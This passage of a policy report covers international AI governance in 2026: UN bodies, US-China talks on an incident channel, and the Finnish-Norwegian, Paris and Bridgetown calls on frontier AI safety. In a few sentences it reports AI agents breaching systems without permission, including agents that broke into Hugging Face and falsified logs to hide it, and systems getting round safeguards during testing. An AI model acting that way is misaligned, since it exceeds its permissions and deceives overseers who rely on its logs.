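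The report's central difficulty is what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The Panel cannot resolve this dilemma, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio went slightly further in a statement issued by the United Nations (2026), saying that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa spoke of risks "to our species".

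The text represents a broad consensus among the Panel's members, but none has to endorse every point and none speaks for a government. The presence of American and Chinese experts on the Panel therefore does not mean that Washington or Beijing agreed to the text's warnings. Still, the experts agreed to them under a General Assembly mandate and with colleagues from every region, which gives the warnings a wider base than the Bletchley process could offer. The Panel may also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, and it published one on 21 September 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

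### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Before it began, the United Nations (2026) announced that they had more than 1,500 written submissions to draw on from governments, companies, civil society and individuals.

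Guterres claimed that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined an AI debate. This cannot be literally true, because every UN member could take part in the Assembly's work on the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. It is more plausible if "debate" means an international meeting devoted to AI governance. The Panel's report cites a similar estimate from the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries were not engaged in major AI governance discussions.

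The programme had four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The co-chairs then wrote a summary of the meeting on their own responsibility. Delegations did not negotiate it line by line, so it does not commit any government, and states had no need to block passages they disliked. A negotiated text would have carried more weight, but governments have only two days at each Dialogue to negotiate one, and the United States rejects UN governance of AI.

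The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first was that AI could help development if countries built capacity and weighed the opportunities against the risks. The others were the need to close divides in computing power, data and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and stronger international cooperation. Safety had been one of the programme's four themes but was not listed as a separate area. The list reflected little of the urgency of the Panel's warnings about catastrophic outcomes, which it had presented on the first day.

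On cooperation, the co-chairs described the UN as a distinctive platform for convening governments because of its universal membership. The United States had voted against nearly the same proposition in February, so the sentence might have been removed if the text had needed US consent.

### New York in 2027

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for development. Resolution 79/325 also requires the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These would be the Dialogue's first joint conclusions worked out between governments, though the resolution does not make them binding.

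The common understandings will inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Both bodies therefore have about a year to show that they are useful, and the Panel may have published only one comprehensive report by then.

Lack of money can keep countries from taking full part. The UN has to staff both bodies from existing resources, and support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. A small government may be entitled to a seat in New York but unable to pay for an expert to fill it. Intergovernmental consultations also run for months, so a country that can send someone only for the two days of the conference will miss most of the bargaining.

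### The Russian draft of November 2026

The consensus of 2024 and 2025 had ended by autumn 2026. In late November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution entitled, in translation, "Support for the functioning of" the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, India and China were among the supporters, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full General Assembly was not due to consider the text until December, although some headlines reported that it had already adopted it.

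All accounts give 79 votes in favour and 57 against. Russian outlets, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a separate vote on trade, so it may have confused the two votes. Reports also differ on whether the committee voted on 24 or 25 November.

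The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI, excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Its sponsors also wanted wider access to the technology for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without diktats from certain countries and corporations. He accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions.

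Opponents gave various reasons, many of them procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its concerns as mainly procedural, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. EconoTimes reports that Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

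In February the European countries voted with Russia and China to appoint the Panel, leaving the United States almost alone. In November they sided with the United States against a text Russia had written about the Panel and the Dialogue, but this was not a Western turn against either body. Most European countries appear to want both to work under the 2025 mandate, and they distrust an attempt to add to it before the review.

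The developing countries did not vote as one bloc either. Mexico supported the draft but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that developing and least developed countries would need to participate meaningfully in the New York Dialogue. This was the most concrete problem raised in the debate, and a resolution on the UN's central role does little to solve it.

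### Military AI and the Security Council

UN members discuss military AI outside the Panel and the Dialogue. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records wide backing in the Assembly for work on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The campaign wants new international law to guarantee human control over the use of force, a demand that those two bodies cannot take up. In November 2026, 72news.ru reported that UN talks on regulating AI-based weapons had been delayed until 2028. A frontier model that a state used for espionage or cyberattacks might not be covered by either track, because it could be too military for the Dialogue and not clearly a weapon for the other talks.

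The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent with a veto, and the UN Charter gives it primary responsibility for peace and security. Its decisions can bind every member state, unlike the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. On 23 September 2026 it heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two months later, according to EconoTimes, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told it that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. These briefings were closer to the concerns of the Bletchley Declaration than most of what governments agreed on in Geneva.

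But the Council is even less representative than the Bletchley summit. The other 178 UN members have no vote in it, and the United States and China can each block a binding decision. At the September meeting, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, CNews reports. Fu Cong accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. Trump, speaking at the UN, said that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

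## Direct talks and rival groupings of the United States and China

Two days after their representatives disagreed about global AI governance in the Security Council, the United States and China announced a bilateral agreement. So far they have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for emergencies. According to the American government, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. If the two countries also agreed on real limits for frontier AI, those limits would cover most of the leading developers without any other state's consent.

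### The agreement of September 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. They planned to open formal negotiations after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 but disagreed about the subjects and the timetable, according to 최, a Beijing correspondent for the South Korean news agency Newspim. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, eventually discussed AI during their trade talks in New York. This put AI on the agenda but also means a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

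Trump lowered expectations before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. The agreement was consistent with that position because it restricts neither country's models.

The White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. It announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry describing the same two measures. The governments also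 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports.

The two sides' accounts were close in September but differed much more after the leaders met again in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue (September) | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, on risks and benefits | China-US AI Dialogue, on risks and benefits |
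| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions |

The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI". The difference probably does not affect the agreement's scope, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that would surpass people in every intellectual field. Under that definition, the channel would cover only systems far more capable than those that have caused incidents so far.

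### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The channel's main purpose would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, the affected government might mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

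But neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

Analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A similar breach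 in China would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's if it did little damage. A low threshold could produce many notifications, while a high one could delay the first call until the harm was done.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is better suited to accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to report it. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo, by contrast, expects technical staff to handle the channel, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Both arrangements could be necessary, because a president would need technical staff to interpret computer logs, but those staff could not stop a military response.

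The hardest part may be getting information from companies, because governments can report only what they know and private developers are usually the first to learn that a model has misbehaved. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a company could pass on falsified records in good faith and mislead both governments. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

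Reporting an accident can also reveal what a country's best models can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

In October, officials were still working on these details. They aimed to have a basic framework for emergencies before the leaders met in November and to decide afterwards how it would work, according to 최, citing the South China Morning Post. They were also considering a permanent body that would include officials, researchers and companies.

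### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Earlier that month, Bessent had hoped that the two countries would exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This would have been a practical step, because China does not belong to the Network of AI safety institutes. But neither side's main public account of the meeting mentioned such an exchange.

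On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a rule for military AI: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions the technology makes, which is a much broader rule. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break this rule but might comply with the one about launching major operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean a commander who weighs the evidence or an officer who approves whatever the system recommends.

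The Chinese account did not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That wording could apply to weapons or equally to a civilian model that escapes its operators. Xinhua presents it as Xi's call, not as something the leaders agreed, and does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel. China may have accepted Bessent's rule in private, but other governments have only the American description of what it accepted.

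Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how this version would work in practice.

On 20 November, Trump separately told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. When a television interviewer asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said the leaders had not gone into definitions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that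 he had warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The two positions are compatible if he wants to agree safeguards only with China and opposes wider regulation, but he has not said so.

No joint text on AI appears to have followed the meeting. The leaders did publish a "Declaration Toward Peace" with Russian President Vladimir Putin, who was also in Shenzhen. Its subjects include strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, from the Romanian outlet Realitatea. AI is not among them. The three states also agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They were therefore able to put sensitive military subjects in writing when they wanted to.

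The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Its main themes include new technologies, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). In AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), Trump says Xi will attend and they will meet there. But on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form. By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating.

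### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Both governments are also building larger groups while they talk to each other. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai, and China offered the city as its seat. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed an agreement to establish it a year later. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. The figures match if the 29 signatories include China. Signing the agreement is only the first step towards a working organisation.

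China presents the organisation as a way to spread the benefits of AI and coordinate its governance. When Li proposed it, he offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones. This continues the approach of China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, but in a body that China leads. Chinese software, training and technical advice could be very valuable to a country that cannot afford to build its own models.

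China is less explicit about what it wants in return. 최 writes that China is using the organisation to extend its influence over international AI governance. A government that trains its officials on Chinese systems and runs public services with them would find it expensive to change suppliers. It might then prefer international standards that suit those systems, even if China never made such support a condition.

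Asia Times reports that some Chinese state media and commentators claim the partnerships frightened Washington into holding AI talks. The timing makes this doubtful, because the governments had already planned to begin formal negotiations after the May summit, two months before the partnerships.

### The American Pax Silica initiative

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The 24 signatories of its non-binding declaration in June 2026 included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India.

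Pax Silica links access to alignment more explicitly than the Chinese organisation does. According to the US State Department, one of Pax Silica's aims is to ensure that aligned nations can develop and use AI on a large scale. Partners can hope for investment, a place in the supply chain and easier access to American technology. In return, the United States expects them to protect sensitive technology from its rivals and to depend less on those rivals for supplies.

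American export rules, which are separate from Pax Silica, show what a country can lose by aligning with the United States. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country with such data centres may therefore have to give up Chinese business to keep its supply of American chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules.

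Trump may have weakened the American offer four days later, when he said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad. If he blocked them, partners could still buy chips or supply materials but would lose one of the main investments they might expect. China could then become a more attractive supplier, even to governments that prefer to work with the United States.

Neither group makes up for the details missing from the two governments' agreement. Pax Silica deals mainly with who can obtain and make the technology, and the Chinese organisation with how countries can share it. A state could belong to either group without testing frontier models.

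### How deep an agreement between two states can be

An agreement between two governments should be easier to reach than one among 28 or 193. The United States and China differ over the UN's role, with China voting for the Scientific Panel and the United States against it. Neither country joined any of the three international calls of late 2026. Direct talks are therefore one of the few places where they can discuss frontier risk with each other. The talks also cover military AI, unlike the Bletchley Declaration and the UN's two AI bodies.

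But so far their agreement is no deeper than the larger ones. Neither government has announced that it wants AI to start a major military operation without a human, so both could probably follow Bessent's rule without changing anything. By contrast, the Seoul commitments required companies to publish safety frameworks by a deadline, and the Council of Europe convention will require its parties to report on what they have done. The incident channel, which the two governments have only promised to build, could require more if it led them to make companies report accidents.

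Analysts disagree about how much further the talks can go. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for future cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

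McGuire's reason is that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more freedom to approve talks, but considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If both are right, the talks depend on a lead that China is trying to eliminate, and American support for them could weaken as China catches up. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, an arrangement that China has little reason to accept permanently.

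The two governments also accuse each other of unfair competition. Bessent has criticised Chinese companies for distilling American models, which means training smaller models on the larger ones' answers. China replies that this is normal industry practice. Bessent also argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. On that view, slowing down to make a model safer could look like a risk.

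Vague wording has allowed the leaders to agree despite this mistrust. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that they used the same phrase, "strategic stability", to mean different things. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity is useful in a general statement about relations, but an incident channel needs precise wording because officials on both ends would have to know, within hours, whether an event was serious enough to report.

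## Three international calls on AI safety in late 2026

While the United States and China negotiated with each other, other governments launched three non-binding calls on AI safety in nine weeks. Finland and Norway published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. France followed with the Paris Call on 9 November, and the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers took up frontier risk again, seven months after governments had left it out of the New Delhi Declaration, and sought support beyond the governments that usually write such texts.

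### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) just before world leaders met at the UN General Assembly. The text is about a page long. Governments at Bletchley had warned of harm that frontier models might cause, but the leaders who endorsed this call could point to incidents that had already happened, including AI systems that got round safeguards during testing and entered real computer systems without permission.

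They made separate demands of companies, governments and UN members:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
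- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds because the leaders addressed it to companies without promising laws that would require the tests. A developer could meet it by requiring tests in its internal policy, as several had already done after the Seoul summit. Testing before release would also do little about the incidents the leaders described, some of which happened during testing.

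The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the call. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" an institution for AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call does not set up an agency, define thresholds or require testing.

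The call adds an international consequence to the capability thresholds discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. If a model crossed one, states would meet. The call does not specify what they would decide, whether the developer would have to stop work in the meantime, or how they would verify that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Who endorsed the call

In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both endorsed the call, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had endorsed it.

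| Region | States endorsing at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia and Oceania | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

Half of these 20 states had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. The newcomers were mostly small northern European countries, but included Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa. Under the World Bank's 2023 income groups, five of the 20 were developing countries (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye), or a quarter, compared with more than a third at Bletchley. None of the 20 was in Latin America.

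The absences at launch mattered more for frontier AI. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were all missing. None of the seven leading developers that Britain had named in 2023 was based in any of the 20 countries. The leaders were therefore calling for control of models that companies in other countries were building.

Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and repeated its proposal for an institution. Five days earlier, he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality. His support gives the proposal a better chance of reaching the UN's agenda, but only member states can create the institution.

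Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders' approach was too slow because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He argued that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, and to make developers liable. He said prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

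His criticism applies well to the European Commission, which endorsed the call and can already enforce the EU's AI Act. Norway and Kenya have far less power over an American developer, so an appeal for international standards makes more sense for them. Governments could also enforce today's laws while negotiating an institution.

### How France brought companies into the Paris Call

President Macron convened about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the meeting as continuing talks that political leaders and AI executives held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. Participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Yoshua Bengio and representatives of civil society.

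The resulting text has several names in English. The French word *sécurité* means both safety and security, and news reports have translated it both ways. The official English version from the Élysée, the French president's office, is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government calls the text a declaration. The text is separate from the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit.

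Before the Paris Call, 16 companies had made commitments at Seoul in 2024, and governments and companies had issued a joint statement on testing at Bletchley. The French presidency nevertheless presented the Call as the first text to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. The Call differs from the earlier texts in how much of it applies to both governments and companies. Governments, researchers and developers all undertook to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

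The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) covers frontier risk in more detail than any earlier joint text by governments and companies. It addresses misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as greater autonomy, loss of control and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include testing methods and stress-test results. They expected the Network of AI safety institutes to help make evaluations comparable and available to countries in different regions.

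### What the signatories promised

The wording of the promises varies in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control. On incidents, the signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems "essential". But they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about them and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text does not specify who must alert whom, or how quickly.

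The promise on shutdowns explicitly applies during training and internal use. This closes a gap in the Seoul ministers' text, whose passage on risk frameworks covered only models available commercially or to the public. It would also cover the kind of incident that prompted the Nordic call, in which a system escaped its limits before release. However, the promise requires developers to be able to stop a model but sets no point at which they must do so. The companies' promise at Seoul was more demanding because it required them to give up a model if its risks stayed above their own thresholds.

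Shutdown mechanisms do not help with models that anyone can download and run, because the original developer no longer controls the copies. The developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone alters a downloaded model to stop it refusing harmful requests. They did not commit to preventing it, and they stressed the benefits of open models for research and safety. Hugging Face, which hosts such models for download, was among the signatories.

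The commitment to independent evaluation is similarly qualified. Developers will support it where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets outside experts test its models could carry on as before, and one that does not could argue that a particular test was inappropriate. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise could constrain developers in a country with demanding standards, but it means little where no authority has set any.

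Governments undertook to offer confidential channels through which employees and others could report systemic risks without retaliation. This is one of the few promises in the text that a government could carry out by itself and that outsiders could check. Governments also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. One reason they gave was legal certainty for companies, so clearer liability rules could protect developers as well as victims.

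*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadline or penalty and gives no one the job of checking whether signatories keep their promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes that the French communiqué also had no timetable or sanctions.

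### Who signed in Paris and who only attended

Official lists differ on which governments signed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and gives the same signing date for all nine.

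These are the nine governments whose leaders took part in the meeting. The three extra governments may have signed after Canada published its list, which was still being updated, or Dutch officials may have mistaken participants for signatories. British and Japanese comments after the meeting do not settle the question. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

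According to the Canadian list, the British, Japanese and Sierra Leonean leaders attended without signing. The US treasury secretary also attended, but the United States is on neither list. The UN and the OECD sent representatives but are not listed as signatories. Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. That cannot mean everyone at the meeting signed.

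Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and four civil society signatories, among them Bengio's organisation LawZero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the seven leading developers named at Bletchley, accepted commitments in Paris that their own government did not join. But Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. No Chinese company was on either list.

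Two weeks later, Macron claimed the support of 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders. The Canadian list has six governments and ten companies. Some of the increase could be new signatories, since the text remained open. The 18 leaders could also include heads of international organisations or more than one leader from the same country, as with Finland's two endorsements of the Call for Control.

Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had already endorsed the Call for Control, and the sixth was France, the host. None of the six is a developing country, and the Dutch list adds only Sierra Leone. The Paris Call therefore brought in important AI developers but did little to widen the group of countries.

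### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados took a different approach two weeks after the Paris meeting. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer, so it had little technical or commercial power to offer. But the UN's involvement could connect the summit to an organisation in which every state already has a place.

The summit mainly called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, by about November 2027. The Call for Control and the Paris Call set no such deadline. A deadline makes failure easier to see, but this one leaves little time. Governments needed almost a year just to agree on the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can regulate anyone. A framework that required developers to reduce risks would be much harder to negotiate.

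The call also excludes military uses, just as the mandate of the UN's two AI bodies does. Both exclusions have the same drawback, since companies and armed forces can use the same frontier model.

A fund of about $3 billion for capacity-building was proposed alongside the framework. Governments had supported capacity-building in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations without naming a sum. The fund would be about 30 times as large as the £80 million collaboration on AI in Africa that Britain and its partners announced at Bletchley, but less than 3 per cent of the €109 billion in commitments that France announced for its own AI sector in 2025. Shared equally among roughly 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million. That could train officials and pay for a small team of model testers, but it would not buy the computing power needed to develop a frontier model.

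The fund could also support safety directly if some of its money went to testing. But it was only a proposal in November 2026, and it needs contributions before it can pay for anything.

Because the summit produced no negotiated outcome, governments did not have to settle who would pay into the fund or what the framework would require of them. The organisers could set a more ambitious goal than a negotiated text might have allowed, but no state has even a political obligation to meet the deadline.

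### The three calls compared

| Call | Signatories | Main demands | Duties | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 32 states and the Commission by late November | Testing before release, shared incident reports, access to evaluation in all regions, and a possible international institution | None in law; no deadline or defined thresholds | Not mentioned |
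| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states and ten companies, per the Prime Minister of Canada; nine states and nine companies, per Government.nl | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts and protection for whistleblowers | None in law; specific promises by companies and governments, but no deadline or penalty | Not mentioned |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November 2026 | No negotiated text for states to sign | Multilateral framework for managing risks within a year; fund of about $3 billion | None | Excluded |

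On paper, the Call for Control comes closest to combining Bletchley's focus on frontier risk with the UN's breadth. Its endorsers want controls on frontier models. They also want every region to have the expertise to evaluate those models, and the UN's members to consider an institution. Like the Scientific Panel in July, they treat access to AI and protection from its risks as parts of the same problem.

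Its membership does not yet match that aim. By late November, 32 states had endorsed it, about a sixth of the UN's members and only four more than had agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the start. The new call goes further than the declaration, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for putting its demands into practice, have not endorsed it, although both signed the declaration.

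The Paris Call has a weaker connection to the UN. Its signatories cited the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control as groundwork, along with the G7 and Seoul texts, but did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. The signatories could make the evaluation framework useful to other countries by publishing good test methods and results, but most governments would still be using a system that a few states and companies had designed.

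Bridgetown offered a route through the UN and money for countries that need it, but left the negotiation for later. Governments will have two chances to negotiate before the deadline, at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and during the review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens that September. The Assembly could create a new body without American support, since it appointed the Scientific Panel over Washington's objection, but its resolutions could not force an American or Chinese developer to admit inspectors.

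## The criticism that developing countries were left out

The organisers of the Bridgetown summit wanted countries without AI developers to have more say in how the world manages the technology. The usual evidence that these countries have had too little say comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published in September 2024, two years before the summit. The body examined seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none.

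The advisory body, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, was set up to recommend how the world should govern AI. It used the count to argue for a larger UN role.

### How the advisory body counted

The seven initiatives were very different in form and in who could join.

| Initiative | Form | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
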